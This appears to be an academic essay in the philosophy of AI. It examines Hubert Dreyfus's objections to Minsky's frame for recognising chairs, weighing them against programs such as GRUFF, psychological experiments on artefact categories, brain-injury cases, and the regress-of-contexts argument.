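GRUFF gives each measurement of size or angle a score between 0 and 1. For the height of a seat, the score is 0 up to 27.5 centimetres, rises steadily to 1 at 40, stays there until 60 and falls steadily back to 0 at 110. GRUFF multiplies the scores for a plain chair together, so a single zero rules the object out. A stool that is ideal except for a seat 35 centimetres high scores (35 − 27.5) / (40 − 27.5) = 0.6. A back counts as extra evidence. If the plain chair scores *a* and the back scores *b*, the straight-back chair scores *a* + *b* − *ab*, so adding a back that scores 0.5 would raise the low stool's score to 0.6 + 0.5 − 0.3 = 0.8.

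Given an armchair lying in any position, GRUFF first collects the surfaces that are large enough to sit on but smaller than a table top. This leaves the seat, the front of the back, and the underside of the seat. For each surface, the program calculates how high it would be if the chair were turned to make it level. It rejects the back because nothing would hold it up at the right height, and the underside because an upside-down armchair would not stand firmly enough. It then looks for an upright surface behind the remaining seat and a pair of level surfaces beside it to serve as arms.

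In the first published test, GRUFF examined 101 shapes, 38 of which their designers considered to be chairs. It recognised 37 of these and missed one that had no unbroken surface of the right size to sit on. It also accepted 17 of the 63 shapes that were not meant as chairs, so nearly a third of the 54 shapes it classified as chairs were something else. One was a rubbish bin, which can be used as a seat when turned upside down.

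The same problem remained when Stark and Bowyer (1992), in *Indexing Function-Based Categories for Generic Recognition*, extended the program to other furniture and tried it on more than 250 objects. The results largely agreed with human judgment, but the biggest disagreements again came from objects that could serve the purpose in some unusual position, which Stark and Bowyer attributed to their purely functional definitions. According to the publication list in Bowyer's *Object Recognition Based on Functionality*, the project continued until 1998, with extensions to dishes, objects with moving parts and physical interaction with the things recognised.

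To compare GRUFF's scores with human judgments, Woods and colleagues put 37 real objects in a room, including the upside-down bin, and asked 32 students to rate each one's "chair-ness". The students gave the bin about half marks. For each object, the program adjusted its limits to fit the ratings of the other 36, then scored that object as a plain chair. Its scores were off by about 0.07 on average, on a scale from 0 to 1. The students' ratings had a standard deviation of about 0.12, so by Papert's standard the program was within the range of variation among people.

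But the instructions made the agreement easier to reach. The students had to judge whether an object *could be used* as a chair, to consider only its shape, and to assume that it was made of suitable materials. These instructions left out much of what Dreyfus thought mattered. If the students had been asked whether there was a chair in the corner, few would have half agreed that the bin was one. The researchers also supplied the measurements of each object, so the experiment tested GRUFF's scoring and not its ability to see.

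GRUFF includes very little about the human body and has no figure that sits down. Its makers took limits for dimensions such as height and width from published research on furniture and workplace design, and they marked out the empty spaces that a sitter would occupy. Ho objects that even this is not a proper account of function, because GRUFF defines ordinary and Balans chairs separately, each by its visible features, and so never captures what makes both of them chairs. The objection has some force, because GRUFF covers four main kinds of chair (ordinary, Balans, lounge and high chairs), and a kind that its makers had not foreseen could easily fit none of them.

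Grabner, Gall and Van Gool (2011), in *What Makes a Chair a Chair?*, detect chairs by testing where a person could sit. Their method places a seated human figure at different points in a three-dimensional reconstruction of a scene. It judges the fit by how close the figure's surface comes to the surfaces in the scene and whether the two pass through each other. The method needed only a few chairs as training examples and also worked well on benches and sofas. This helps a robot looking for somewhere to seat an elderly person, but as a definition of a chair the method has the same weakness as GRUFF, because it finds places where a person can sit, whatever people call them.

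The figure in that method has a shape but no weight. Wu, Misra and Chirikjian (2019), in *Is That a Chair?*, simulated a body with both. Theirs has nine rigid parts and eighteen joint angles, with limits that keep it from bending in ways a person could not. They left off the arms and feet as unimportant for sitting. The program first drops the object itself to find the positions in which it comes to rest. For each position it then drops the body from just above the object 54 times, facing eighteen directions and starting from three places, and examines how the body lands. A landing counts as sitting if the joints are close to those of a model posture, the trunk is upright, the thighs are level, and the height is within set limits. The program scores the best position by the formula

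*S* = *N* × *H*² / (*J* × *L*),

where *N* is the number of successful landings, *H* their average height, and *J* and *L* the average errors in the joint angles and in the tilt of the body's parts. The researchers squared the height because that worked better on their training examples. With only twenty chairs to learn from, the method outperformed two deep-learning programs that went by appearance, when nobody told the programs which way up the objects were.

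Their written definition requires only that a typical person be able to sit stably above the ground, with the weight on the buttocks and thighs and the trunk more or less upright. But the program counts a landing as sitting only if both thighs and either the head or the chest touch the object. A stool meets the written definition, which doesn't require a back, but would fail this test. The test thus adds a structural requirement to the functional one, much as Minsky recommended, although the researchers present their definition as based on interaction.

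None of these programs does the analysis of forces and strengths that Minsky had in mind for the second try. GRUFF checks only shape and balance, Grabner and colleagues' method checks only fit, and Wu and colleagues treat every object as perfectly rigid. A full-size chair folded from newspaper could therefore pass all three tests.

### Dreyfus's three objections

Dreyfus made his objections to the chair frame in 1979, before the bridge-definition and any of these programs. He called frames a step forward because their slots and defaults supply expectations. Edmund Husserl, the founder of phenomenology, had described perception as a search for features the perceiver already expects, and in 1972 Dreyfus had complained that no program worked this way. But Husserl spent some twenty years trying to spell out what people expect of everyday objects, found that he had to include more and more of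 what they know about the world, and at seventy-five called himself "a perpetual beginner". Dreyfus saw signs that Minsky was setting out on the same path.

Dreyfus's first, holistic objection is that a program cannot start from legs and backs because people recognise these only within a chair. Part of the reply was available at the time. A program can guess that it is looking at a chair, check whether the thing underneath could be a leg, and then keep or drop the guess. Papert had described a program by Adolfo Guzman that did something similar with drawings of blocks. A place where two edges meet in a T is weak evidence on its own of which region belongs to which object, but the program combined many such clues to work out the whole arrangement.

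GRUFF provides a better reply. It treats every shape as a possible chair, so that assumption does not help it, yet it finds the seat and back of most real chairs by measuring surfaces. These measurements are not "context-free", as Dreyfus could point out, since a height of 40 to 60 centimetres matters only because of how people sit. But the programmers wrote this piece of context down as a pair of numbers. GRUFF is evidence that the objection is wrong as it stands, at least when the program is given an object's complete shape. Woods and colleagues wrote in 1995 that nobody could yet extract such shapes reliably from ordinary images, so GRUFF does not show whether a program could find a seat in a cluttered room without first recognising the chair.

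Dreyfus next objects that "something one can sit on", treated as one more feature, does not distinguish ordinary chairs from saddles, thrones and toilets. The seventeen mistakes in GRUFF's first test support this objection, as does Minsky's own 1986 remark that definitions by purpose are too loose. Thrones and saddles are Dreyfus's weaker examples, because a throne is a chair and a saddle would probably fail GRUFF's requirement for a level, stable seat at the right height. Toilets and upturned bins are harder cases.

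The best reply is that the chair frame does not have to exclude them on its own. A system that also has a frame for toilets, with slots for a bowl and a cistern, can use that frame whenever it fits better. Going by Minsky's 1968 estimate, a household contains perhaps a few thousand kinds of object, so writing the extra frames is only a matter of labour. But besides objecting that the feature is too broad, Dreyfus held that nobody can separate the function of a chair from human know-how and customs. The upside-down bin differs from a stool mainly in what people made it for and what they usually do with it, and neither is visible in its shape. A programmer can add the fact that bins are for rubbish, but whether facts of this kind can ever amount to the customs themselves is a larger question, which belongs with Dreyfus's account of chairs as equipment.

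The remaining objection concerns the method of excuses. Dreyfus agreed with Minsky that recognising toy and ornamental chairs requires responding to art and play, but asked which elementary features a program would use to recognise art and play. These practices are even more loosely organised than sitting, so he saw no reason to expect them to be easier to represent than chairs. Minsky's clues partly answer this. In a furnished doll's house, a program could notice, without understanding play, that a tiny chair stands beside a table and a bed that are tiny in the same proportion. This would not help with a single small chair on a shelf, which might be a toy, a salesman's sample or a model for a stage set. A program could use the clue "children playing" only if it could already tell playing from fighting.

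Minsky also required every frame that fits to fill a slot in some larger frame. A nursery frame would have a slot for toys, so a chair ten centimetres high could be accepted as a toy, but the program would still need a way to select the nursery frame.

The later programs avoided the problem by having programmers or users decide beforehand whether size matters. GRUFF normally uses an object's actual size, so it rejects a doll's-house chair as too small. An option lets users first scale the object to the volume of a typical chair, in which case the same toy can pass. Wu and colleagues mention the doll's-house chair as a difficulty for programs that go by appearance. But their own program scales the simulated body to the size of the object, so it also accepts a toy chair unless the limits on sitting height rule it out.

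## Why Dreyfus thought a chair depends on human activity and bodies

These objections to the chair frame rest on a more general argument, which Dreyfus sketched in a few sentences in 1972 and filled out seven years later. He never set it out in steps, but it has roughly four premises:

1. What makes something a chair is its role in sitting.
2. It has this role only within a network of practices, other equipment, and bodies that tire and bend.
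3. To recognise a chair is to grasp this role.
4. Nobody can break such a grasp down into separate facts.

If all four premises are true, no list of facts is enough to recognise a chair. The conclusion does not strictly depend on premise 2, but that premise gives Dreyfus his main reason for premise 4, since someone who grasps the role of a chair would have to grasp the whole network too. What such a grasp consists of is a large question, and each of the first three premises is also open to doubt.

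The network Dreyfus described in 1979 includes tables, floors and lamps, and skills such as eating, writing and giving lectures. A chair also presupposes what he calls "certain facts about human beings", namely that they get tired and that their bodies bend in certain ways. So by his own wording, some of the network consists of facts, which is hard to reconcile with his 1972 remark that fatigue and the shape of the body are no easier to isolate than the chair.

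### Equipment and the lived body

The idea of such a network comes from Heidegger. In sections 15 to 18 of *Being and Time* (1927), he calls the things people use equipment and says that no item of equipment could exist entirely by itself. A pen is for writing, which also takes ink, paper, a desk and light. People use each item for a purpose, which serves a further purpose, and the series ends in a way of living. As Dreyfus explains in *The Current Relevance of Merleau-Ponty's Phenomenology of Embodiment* (1996), a carpenter hammers to fasten pieces of wood, fastens them to build a house, and does all this for the sake of being a carpenter. Similarly, a bookkeeper uses a chair to sit at a desk, sits there to finish the accounts, and does all this for the sake of being a bookkeeper.

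Heidegger also distinguished two ways of experiencing a tool. While a tool works, its user attends to the job and hardly notices the tool, which is then "ready-to-hand". When it fails, the user notices it, and it becomes "present-at-hand". Coeckelbergh (2018), in *Skillful coping with and through technologies*, gives the example of writing a paper on a computer, which the writer does not notice until the operating system crashes. Most people ignore an office chair in the same way until a castor comes off. Minsky's frame describes a chair by its legs, seat and back, which people find when they stop using the chair and inspect it. Heidegger and Dreyfus thought this inspection depends on an earlier familiarity with sitting, so a description of a chair should not start from its parts. Gehrman and Schwenkler, in *Hubert Dreyfus on Practical and Embodied Intelligence*, see this priority of practical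 over theoretical intelligence as the one conviction behind all of Dreyfus's work.

The order in which people learn things doesn't show that a machine must learn them in the same order. Heidegger himself allowed that one can describe the network formally, as a system of relations, but he warned that such a description may lose the network's real content.

Heidegger wrote little about the body, so for that part of the argument Dreyfus relied on Merleau-Ponty's *Phenomenology of Perception* (1945), which treats perception as a bodily skill. To feel that a cloth is silk, a person has to move a hand over it in a certain way and know roughly what to expect. The skill carries over from one part of the body to another, so people can recognise a rough surface by hand, foot or eye. Dreyfus argued in 1972 that a computer could do this only by listing an object's visible and tangible traits separately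 and comparing the lists. Someone who bumps into a chair in the dark and then sits down on it doesn't seem to make or compare such lists.

Dreyfus also thought that having a body gives people a more flexible test of success. A program checks whether an object has certain features, but a person can sense whether things are going well. Merleau-Ponty describes how visitors to a gallery move, without thinking about it, to the distance from which they see a picture best. Similarly, people shift in an unfamiliar armchair until they are comfortable, with no final posture in mind.

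All this describes how perception feels, and it cannot rule out calculations that people don't notice. Dreyfus conceded as much about a related set of objections, drawn from the flexibility of language and behaviour. He wrote that they were "based on appearances" and would not necessarily convince a committed opponent.

The psychologist James J. Gibson introduced the term "affordance" for what an object lets a given body do. In *The Ecological Approach to Visual Perception* (1979) he wrote that a surface affords sitting if it is level, flat, extended, rigid and about knee-high. A surface at an adult's knee is too high for a toddler, so whether it affords sitting also depends on the sitter. But this dependence is easy to state. GRUFF's limits on seat height cover adults, and a ratio of seat height to leg length would cover everyone else. Affordances therefore support premise 2, but not the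 claim that such knowledge resists being put into facts.

### Flamingos, Japan and three layers of embodiment

Gibson also wrote that mailboxes afford mailing letters. Dreyfus saw that this affordance differs from the others, because nobody could discover it from the length of a human arm and the size of the slot. It also takes experience of a postal system. He therefore distinguished three ways in which having a human body makes a chair something to sit on:

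- *Inborn structure.* People get tired, and their legs fold the right way at the knee. A chair does not afford sitting to a flamingo.
- *General skills.* A chair can invite sitting only once a person has learned to sit.
- *Cultural skills.* Western Europeans grow up sitting on chairs. In traditional Japan, he writes, a chair would not have invited anyone to sit.

Dreyfus's 1979 list of chairs, ways of sitting and occasions mostly concerns cultural skills, such as knowing how to sit demurely at an audition, which has little to do with anatomy. But he thought the purely bodily skills might be "indefinitely large" in number too, since there seems to be no end to the kinds of chair and the graceful, comfortable or secure ways of getting into and out of them.

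Dreyfus's flamingo example shows less than he wanted. If human knees bent backward, as a flamingo's appear to, carpenters would have made seats of a different shape. The shape of a chair therefore depends on the shape of its users' bodies. Minsky could accept this, because his bridge-definition ties each part of a chair to a need of the sitting body.

Dreyfus's Japanese example changed over the years. In 1979 he claimed that chairs would not be equipment for sitting at all if people had no tables, as in traditional Japan or the Australian bush. This is too strong, because Zen abbots in Japan sat in high-backed chairs at ceremonies, and military commanders sat on folding stools in the field, without needing a table. The 1996 claim, that a chair would not have *invited* people in traditional Japan to sit, is weaker and more plausible. The abbot's chair also supports the general point about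 custom, because a foreign visitor might have seen a comfortable seat at the right height, sat in it and caused offence.

Coeckelbergh finds the social side of Dreyfus's account underdeveloped, particularly the relation between skill, meaning and shared practices. This matters for the abbot's chair because the monks and the visitor have the same kind of knees and can sit equally well, so neither of the first two layers explains why only the visitor gets it wrong. Calling the difference a "cultural skill" does not explain how the monks' knowledge of rank connects with what they see when they look at the chair.

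### Husserl's unfinished description

Dreyfus expected trouble with any attempt to write the network down, partly because Husserl had struggled for so long to describe everyday objects. Someone who sees the front of a house takes it to have a back, and Husserl called such expectations about the object itself its "inner horizon". The "outer horizon" is the background that the person takes for granted, which in the end includes everything they know about the world. For a dining chair, the inner horizon would include the underside of the seat, and the outer horizon would include the room, the meal and the custom of sitting down to eat.

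Dreyfus illustrates how expectation and sensation work together with the example of someone who reaches for water and gets milk by mistake. The first sip tastes of neither, and the natural reaction is to spit it out. But the person is at a meal, so milk is a more sensible guess than, say, petrol. Once they have guessed milk, they can tell whether it is fresh or sour. Dreyfus thought a computer could at best test a series of definite hypotheses against fixed data, whereas a person's expectation and sensation both start out vague and become definite together.

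For each type of object, Husserl wanted to separate the features a perceiver can count on from those that are merely likely. Dreyfus matched these with the fixed top level of a frame and its default values. When Husserl looked more closely, he found that even one type of object led to "extensive disciplines". His examples were a thing in space, humanity and culture, each of which needed its own theory. His student Heidegger concluded that Husserl had begun in the wrong place. The background of practices (the outer horizon) determines which of an object's features (the inner horizon) matter, so nobody could claim progress on the inner horizon before clarifying the outer one.

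Minsky also noticed this dependence on wider context. He wrote in the frames paper that trading takes place in a context of law, trust and convention, and that most transactions would be almost meaningless without these other facts. He took this as a reason to represent more facts, while Dreyfus took it as a sign that the work of representing them would never end.

Husserl's experience is a warning, but it is weak evidence that the task is impossible. He wanted to know what is essential to each type of object, and he had no machine to test whether a partial description was good enough for some purpose. GRUFF found most chairs with a short list of measurements and no outer horizon beyond what its programmers had built into the limits. Husserl also used the phrase "infinite task" with admiration, to describe science as a whole, so it was not quite the sad admission that Dreyfus makes of it.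 His experience does count against Minsky's expectation that new entries would soon become hard to find, as does Cyc's long growth.

### Role, shape and the maker's purpose

Premise 1 is less obvious than it sounds because an object's role could mean what it can do, what people usually do with it, or what its maker meant it for. These can differ. For example, the maker of a roped-off museum chair meant people to sit in it, but nobody does.

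Many psychologists think people classify an artefact by its maker's purpose. Paul Bloom proposed in 1996 that people take something to be a chair if the best explanation of its appearance and possible uses is that somebody meant to make a chair. Kelemen and Carey (2007) call the originally intended function an artefact's essence, which determines its surface properties, the uses it can serve and the kind of thing it is. Children start to reason like this in their early school years. Casler and Kelemen (2005) review experiments about an object made for stretching clothes but used every day to exercise a bad back. Five-year-olds judged that it was really for stretching clothes and belonged with the laundry, not with gym equipment.

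If this is right, both sides of the dispute can use it. "Somebody made this for one person to sit on" is a short statement that separates a stool from an upturned bin, which GRUFF could not do. A defender of Minsky could add it to the frame. A defender of Dreyfus could answer that a maker can intend to produce a chair only where people already know what chairs are, so the statement depends on the whole practice. That is a fair account of how chairs come to exist, but it does not show that a program needs the whole practice to use the statement, as long as somebody tells the program what the maker intended.

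Experiments on adults show that people go by more than purpose when deciding what an object is. In *Does Function Provide a Core for Artifact Concepts?*, Malt and Johnson (1989) took twelve ordinary categories, including couches, boats and sweaters, and had people state what each sort of thing is for in enough detail to distinguish it from similar things. They checked with others that the statements brought the right category to mind. They then described imaginary objects that had the right function but unusual features. One was worn over a shirt to keep the arms and upper body warmer, like a sweater, but it was made of rubber, with buckles across the back and sleeves ending in gloves. Forty people rated whether each object belonged to its category, from 1 (definitely not) to 7 (definitely). Ordinary objects averaged 6.58 and the strange ones 4.35. Five of the twelve strange objects fell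 below the midpoint, labelled "can't decide", although all twelve had the right function.

In a second experiment with 56 other people, the researchers kept the ordinary appearance and changed the purpose. Their imaginary boat always had a wedge shape, a sail, an anchor and wooden sides.

| Version | What the boat-like thing is for | Mean rating across the twelve categories |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | Carrying people over water for work or recreation | 6.54 |
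| Related | Holding criminals or exiles some way offshore | 5.17 |
| Bizarre | Sheltering and moving sea animals on their way back to the wild | 4.67 |
| Denial | Collecting sea life under sterile conditions, with nobody allowed on board | 4.14 |

Even in the last version, seven of the twelve objects scored above the midpoint. Malt and Johnson concluded that having the usual function is neither necessary nor sufficient for belonging to a category. The evidence against sufficiency is stronger, since a mean of 4.14 is close to indecision. They also considered the objection that they had defined the functions too narrowly. In their experiments, a couch was for seating three or four people comfortably or for lying down. A broader definition, "for people to sit on", also fits chairs and stools, so it no longer separates the categories. Dreyfus had made the same complaint about Minsky's "something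 one can sit on".

Bloom's proposal can explain some of these results, because someone who reads about a sail and an anchor may well suppose that the maker meant to build an odd kind of boat. But the sample descriptions in the second experiment all said what someone had made the object for, and appearance still mattered. In an earlier study by Lance Rips, which Malt and Johnson cite, purpose mattered more than appearance. People who read about an umbrella-like object that a manufacturer had made as a lampshade tended to call it a lampshade.

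Dreyfus could reply that he did not have in mind detached judgments such as rating a written description. The students were not looking for somewhere to sit, or for a boat. But he also needs premise 1 to be true of the things people ordinarily call chairs, and the ratings suggest that an object's looks affect what people call it independently of its role. Role probably explains why there is a category of chairs at all, but it does not settle every case by itself.

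### Sorting chairs without knowing their use

Even if premise 1 were entirely true, premise 3 would not follow. A coin is money only because of mints, laws, shops and the trust that other people will accept it. A vending machine has no information about these, but it can still identify coins by their size, weight and metal because mints keep those features constant. Chairs vary much more, but they have to fit human bodies, so shape is a fairly good guide to whether something is a chair.

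Children commonly extend the name of an unfamiliar object to others of the same shape, and some psychologists explain this by saying that an orderly shape is a reliable sign of a designed function. Truxaw, Krasnow and colleagues (2006) found that children will set shape aside when they learn what an object is for, especially if the experimenter draws attention to its function. Information about what the maker intended was neither necessary nor sufficient for this, and facts about present or possible uses also worked. Defeyter, Hearing and German (2009) concluded that judging what an object is for and deciding what category it belongs to are separate tasks, which draw on different information as children develop. This difference would be odd if Dreyfus were right that recognising a chair simply is grasping its role.

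Lupyan (2026), in *Categorization*, distinguishes using categories to recognise things, as when an animal recognises a new substance as edible, from using them to infer what else is likely to be true of those things. A creature could be good at recognising chairs but unable to infer anything about sitting.

Pigeons seem to be such creatures. In 1988 Ramesh Bhatt, Edward Wasserman and colleagues reported teaching pigeons to peck one of four keys when they saw a photograph of a cat, a flower, a car or a chair. The birds then chose the right key much more often than chance for photographs they had never seen. They had learned which key brought food, and nothing in the training involved sitting, tables or being tired. Very young babies can also tell chairs from other furniture. In 1996 Gundeep Behl-Chadha found that after infants of three to four months had looked at pictures of various chairs,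 they treated couches, beds and tables as something new. Infants of that age cannot sit up by themselves, so they lack the second of the three layers as well as the third.

Dreyfus's argument about neural networks, which learn from examples, is also relevant to such cases. Any two things are alike in indefinitely many ways, so no set of examples determines how a learner will treat the next case. If a network groups an object with chairs where people would not, we can say either that it failed to generalise or that it was using a different but equally possible category all along. Dreyfus suggested that people generalise alike because they have similar bodies. Brain structure limits their possible responses. The body also affects what a child encounters early and often, since things within reach come up more than things that are too big or too far away. People's measure of success, a sense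 of being in balance with their surroundings, depends on the body too. He called the odds against a network without a body learning to group things as people do "overwhelming".

This is a serious problem, but bodies are not the only solution to it. A teacher can choose the examples, their order and which answers count as right. Dreyfus grants that the trainer decides the order when people supply the examples. The pigeons' trainers also supplied the reward. With that help, the birds generalised roughly as people do, although a pigeon's body would lead it to treat a chair as a perch. This leaves the argument with a narrower claim, that somebody with human interests had to mark the right answers. That may help explain where the category came from, but a finished sorter no longer needs a trainer.

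Brain damage provides another test. People with apraxia, which often follows damage to the left side of the brain, mishandle objects even though they can still move their limbs. *Impaired Communication Between the Dorsal and Ventral Stream* notes that they can identify objects by sight. *Inborn and experience-dependent models of categorical brain organization* cites four studies in which patients could be far worse at using objects than at naming them or knowing what they are for. According to *Facilitation of Function and Manipulation Knowledge of Tools*, knowing what an object is for and knowing how to handle it may depend on separate regions of the brain.

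One patient, Case AA, could still recognise objects that he could no longer use well. *Preserved Tool Knowledge in the Context of Impaired Action Knowledge* compares him with six control subjects. He was poor at producing the actions that go with objects, and he scored 47 per cent on questions about the precise use of tools, against the controls' 93. Yet he made no mistakes in matching objects with others of the same kind, where the controls averaged 94 per cent. When he matched objects by what they are for, he scored 87 per cent and the controls 89. His knowledge of function was not perfect, since he scored only 73 per cent on direct questions about it that every control answered correctly.

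The opposite pattern also occurs. Melvyn Goodale and David Milner studied a woman known as D.F., who had lost the ability to recognise objects by their shape. She could not say how a slot was tilted, but she turned a card to the correct angle when posting it through the slot. She could still use her hand skilfully without the recognition that, on Merleau-Ponty's account, goes with that skill.

These cases count against any theory that recognising an object requires running through the movements for using it. Dreyfus did not hold quite that theory. He could reply that the patients learned what the objects were while their bodies worked normally and kept that learning after the injury, and that the tests concerned handheld tools and did not involve sitting. A better test would use people who never had the relevant skill. In 2014 Gilles Vannuscorps and colleagues described a person born without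 arms who identified handheld objects about as well as people with arms do. Identifying such objects evidently does not require experience of handling things with one's hands.

Objects that nobody has seen before provide a better defence of premise 3. Winston pointed out in his thesis that a flat rock serves as a table to a hungry person, although it looks nothing like one. He proposed linking TABLE to FOOD in the program and describing an arch as "something to walk through". Dreyfus objected that walking through is itself a bodily skill. Either programmers would have to write out much of what people know about walking and eating just by having bodies, or computers would need bodies and appetites of their own. The simulated sitter of Wu and colleagues falls between the two, as a crude body inside a program. It can recognise some seats of unfamiliar shape, but it can't determine when anyone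 would want one.

So premise 3 is false if recognising means picking out ordinary chairs. It is much more plausible if recognising means picking out chairs of any design, and nearly true by definition if it means understanding what a chair is. Dreyfus needs the same meaning throughout, so the whole argument works only as a claim about understanding.

### People who cannot sit

A different difficulty about bodies is that someone who cannot sit may still understand chairs. A woman whose hips and knees have never bent could grow up among people who sit. She would know that an elderly visitor will want a chair, that a tall stool won't suit him, and that it would be rude to give him the chair the dog sleeps on. One could say that she doesn't know what sitting feels like, but it would be strange to say that she doesn't understand chairs.

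Harry Collins, a British sociologist of science, made a criticism of this sort in a 1996 review of *What Computers Still Can't Do*. He agreed that a community's language depends on the bodies of its members. If nobody's knees bent, there would presumably be no word for a chair. But he thought an individual needs far less of a body than the community does, because people can learn a great deal about an activity by talking with those who take part in it. He later tested this idea on himself, after years of talking with physicists who study gravitational waves. He and one of the physicists answered the same set of technical questions, and nine researchers in the field compared the answers. Seven could not tell which were the physicist's, and two mistook Collins's answers for the physicist's.

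Collins's main example was Madeleine, a patient of the neurologist Oliver Sacks. She had been blind from birth and could not use her hands to read braille, but she had acquired common sense from books that other people read to her. The makers of a television series had already used her case against Dreyfus, in an episode that set him against Lenat. For chairs, the imaginary woman who has never sat is a better example than Madeleine, who used a wheelchair and must have known more about sitting than most people do.

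Dreyfus replied that Madeleine was nothing like a computer. She had physical and emotional feelings, and a body with an inside and an outside that could move through the world with help. She was also expert at talking to people. All this could have let her imagine what others do and share some of their skill. He thought people use this kind of imagination even to understand short sentences. In an example of Lenat's, Mary sees a dog in the window and wants it. If the story continues "She pressed her nose up against it", readers know at once that "it" is the window. Dreyfus suggested that they imagine being in her place rather than consult facts about noses and glass. The woman who has never sat could use her imagination in the same way, since she gets tired and knows the relief of lying down.

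The reply is reasonable, but if a general acquaintance with tiredness, pain and the difference between inside and outside is enough, then no individual needs knees that bend to understand a chair, and the most memorable part of the 1979 passage applies only to humanity as a whole. Dreyfus had made a similar concession about chess. He thought a being without a body could master the game by playing on an imagined board, provided that it could perceive or imagine positions and act to change them. He did not extend this to everyday life, where he thought the relevant similarities depend on having a body like ours. He also did not show that Madeleine's body was indispensable to her learning, but complained that his opponents ignored the possibility that it was.

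Collins's criticism also helps Minsky less than it may seem to. Collins doubted that computers could master ordinary language, because he thought they lacked a place in human society. In his view, Madeleine and the woman who has never sat learn about chairs by taking part in conversations in which other people correct them, tease them and change the subject. Taking part in these conversations may replace the experience of sitting without being a list of facts about it.

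## Whether recognising a context needs a wider context

The most important of the four premises for machines is that nobody can break an understanding of a chair's role into separate facts. Dreyfus argued for it most carefully in 1972, using sentences as his examples. His argument, the regress of contexts, is that a machine cannot make sense of facts without recognising their context, cannot recognise that context without a wider one, and so on without end.

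"The box was in the pen" comes from Bar-Hillel (1960), in *A Demonstration of the Nonfeasibility of Fully Automatic High Quality Translation*. In the example, Little John looks for his toy box, finds it in the pen and is very happy. Bar-Hillel held that no "existing or imaginable program" could work out that the pen is a playpen. Present language models, which learn about context from text, have proved that prediction wrong. He was thinking of programs with a dictionary and a grammar. He argued that giving them more of the surrounding text would not help, because authors write for readers who already know how big toy boxes are. Using the topics of the neighbouring words would not help either, because a program that did so would treat "The pen was in the inkstand" and "The inkstand was in the pen" alike.

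When Bar-Hillel's colleagues suggested giving the machine the missing knowledge, he dismissed this as a demand for a "universal encyclopedia". He said people know infinitely many facts, for example that a room with exactly eight chairs has more than five, fewer than nine, fewer than ten and so on, though a little arithmetic is enough to derive all of these. Masterman (1959), replying to an earlier paper of Bar-Hillel's that also used the sentence about the box in the pen, argued that fully automatic translation was feasible if the result only had to be reasonably idiomatic. Minsky proposed building enough "common-sense geometrical physics" into a program for it to treat a box inside a fountain pen as unlikely.

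Dreyfus replied to Minsky's proposal with the example of a James Bond film, in which the pen may well be a fountain pen. Bar-Hillel had partly foreseen this difficulty, since he limited his claim to "ordinary circumstances" and admitted that the story might belong to a fairy tale or a dream. But he did not ask how a reader knows that the circumstances are ordinary, which Dreyfus considered the main problem.

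Dreyfus took a second example from Katz and Fodor's *Structure of a Semantic Theory* (1963). In a conversation about intellectual history, "He follows Marx" cannot mean that someone is walking behind Groucho, but it can still mean either that he is a disciple of Karl Marx or that he lived after him. Katz and Fodor considered a theory that would take a sentence, its grammar, its possible meanings and a description of the setting, and work out which meaning speakers would choose. They concluded that a complete theory of this kind is impossible, because almost any knowledge may be needed for some sentence. For example, "alligator shoes" on a shop sign means shoes made of alligator skin, while "horse shoes" means shoes for horses. To read both signs correctly, a person has to know that horses wear shoes and alligators do not.

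Dreyfus accepted the examples but not the conclusion. He wrote that if the knowledge consists of facts, the difficulty of collecting it all shows only that nobody can build such a theory yet. To show that such a theory is impossible, one has to deny that the setting is a collection of facts, and he thought the examples gave grounds for doing so. Unlike an ordinary fact, the setting of a conversation determines which facts matter and what they signify. In a seminar, the follower's politics and date of birth are relevant, but his walking pace is not. The spy film determines what the sizes of boxes and pens signify.

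This shows that a setting plays a different role from the facts it governs, but not that the setting can't be stated. A programmer can write down "This is a spy film" and add the rule that boxes in spy films may be very small. A program could also include the rule that an empty chair is an invitation to sit if it is in a café but not if it is in a museum. Dreyfus therefore also needs to show that the machine could not determine which setting it is in.

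### Weizenbaum's tree and Dreyfus's dilemma

Joseph Weizenbaum of MIT, whose program ELIZA conversed with people by typewriter, had thought more about settings than any other programmer. In *Contextual Understanding by Computers* (1967), he wrote that nobody can understand anything without an established "global context". ELIZA got its global context from a script, which listed key words and ways of responding to them. One script, DOCTOR, made it imitate a psychotherapist.

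Within the global context, ELIZA could set up smaller ones. When it asked whether something was the real reason for a complaint and the user answered "maybe", the program treated the answer as a no and asked for a better reason. A few lines later, after a remark about the user's headache, it treated the same word as a yes. Weizenbaum planned larger scripts that would call on more specialised ones. In a script for an internist, "tone" would mean muscle tone, and in one for an ear specialist it would mean the tone of a sound. He pictured a conversation as a tree, with the global context at the top and smaller contexts nested below it.

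Dreyfus's argument starts from this tree. Suppose a machine sees an empty chair on a low platform. The chair may be the speaker's seat at a lecture, a lot at an auction or a prop in a play, and the machine has to work out which event it is before it can interpret the empty chair. It could look for features that identify the occasion, but there is no obvious limit to the features that might matter, which include the number of people present, the temperature and the day of the week. Each feature is also ambiguous. For example, rows of people face the platform at all three events. These two difficulties, deciding which features are relevant and what they signify, are the same ones that made the machine need a context.

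A wider context would help. If the machine had identified the setting as a social occasion, it could use what people are wearing and doing, and ignore the number of insects in the room. But to identify a social occasion, it would have to tell it apart from other human activity, such as working alone. Human activity belongs to a still wider context, which Dreyfus calls the human life-world. The machine faces the same two difficulties at each level. Because it cannot work up from the bottom of the tree, it must start at the top.

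Dreyfus agrees that there is something like a widest context. Weizenbaum called it a shared culture, and Wittgenstein wrote of "forms of life" that people have to accept as given. But Dreyfus says people take this life-world for granted simply in being people, rather than recognising it by its features. A programmer could try to describe it from the inside, but everything people experience reflects human concerns in some way, so without a particular interest to guide the selection, the programmer again faces endless facts.

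He sums up the difficulty as an antinomy, Kant's word for two incompatible claims that both seem unavoidable:

- *Thesis:* "there must always be a broader context", because otherwise the machine cannot tell relevant facts from irrelevant ones.
- *Antithesis:* "there must be an ultimate context, which requires no interpretation", because otherwise the regress never ends and the programmer can never begin.

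The argument is weakest when applied to the ultimate context. A machine would need features to recognise that context, but its makers can build it to assume one instead. DOCTOR's script allowed only for a psychiatric interview, so the program didn't have to recognise that it was in one. The makers of a household robot could likewise build in the assumption that it is on Earth, indoors and among people who get tired. By Dreyfus's own account, people take their ultimate context for granted too.

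Dreyfus can reply that an assumption with so little content would not let the machine work out which facts matter in narrower contexts, and that one with enough content to do so would have to contain the whole human form of life, which nobody can write out. That may be true, but it restates premise 4, so the regress cannot prove that premise.

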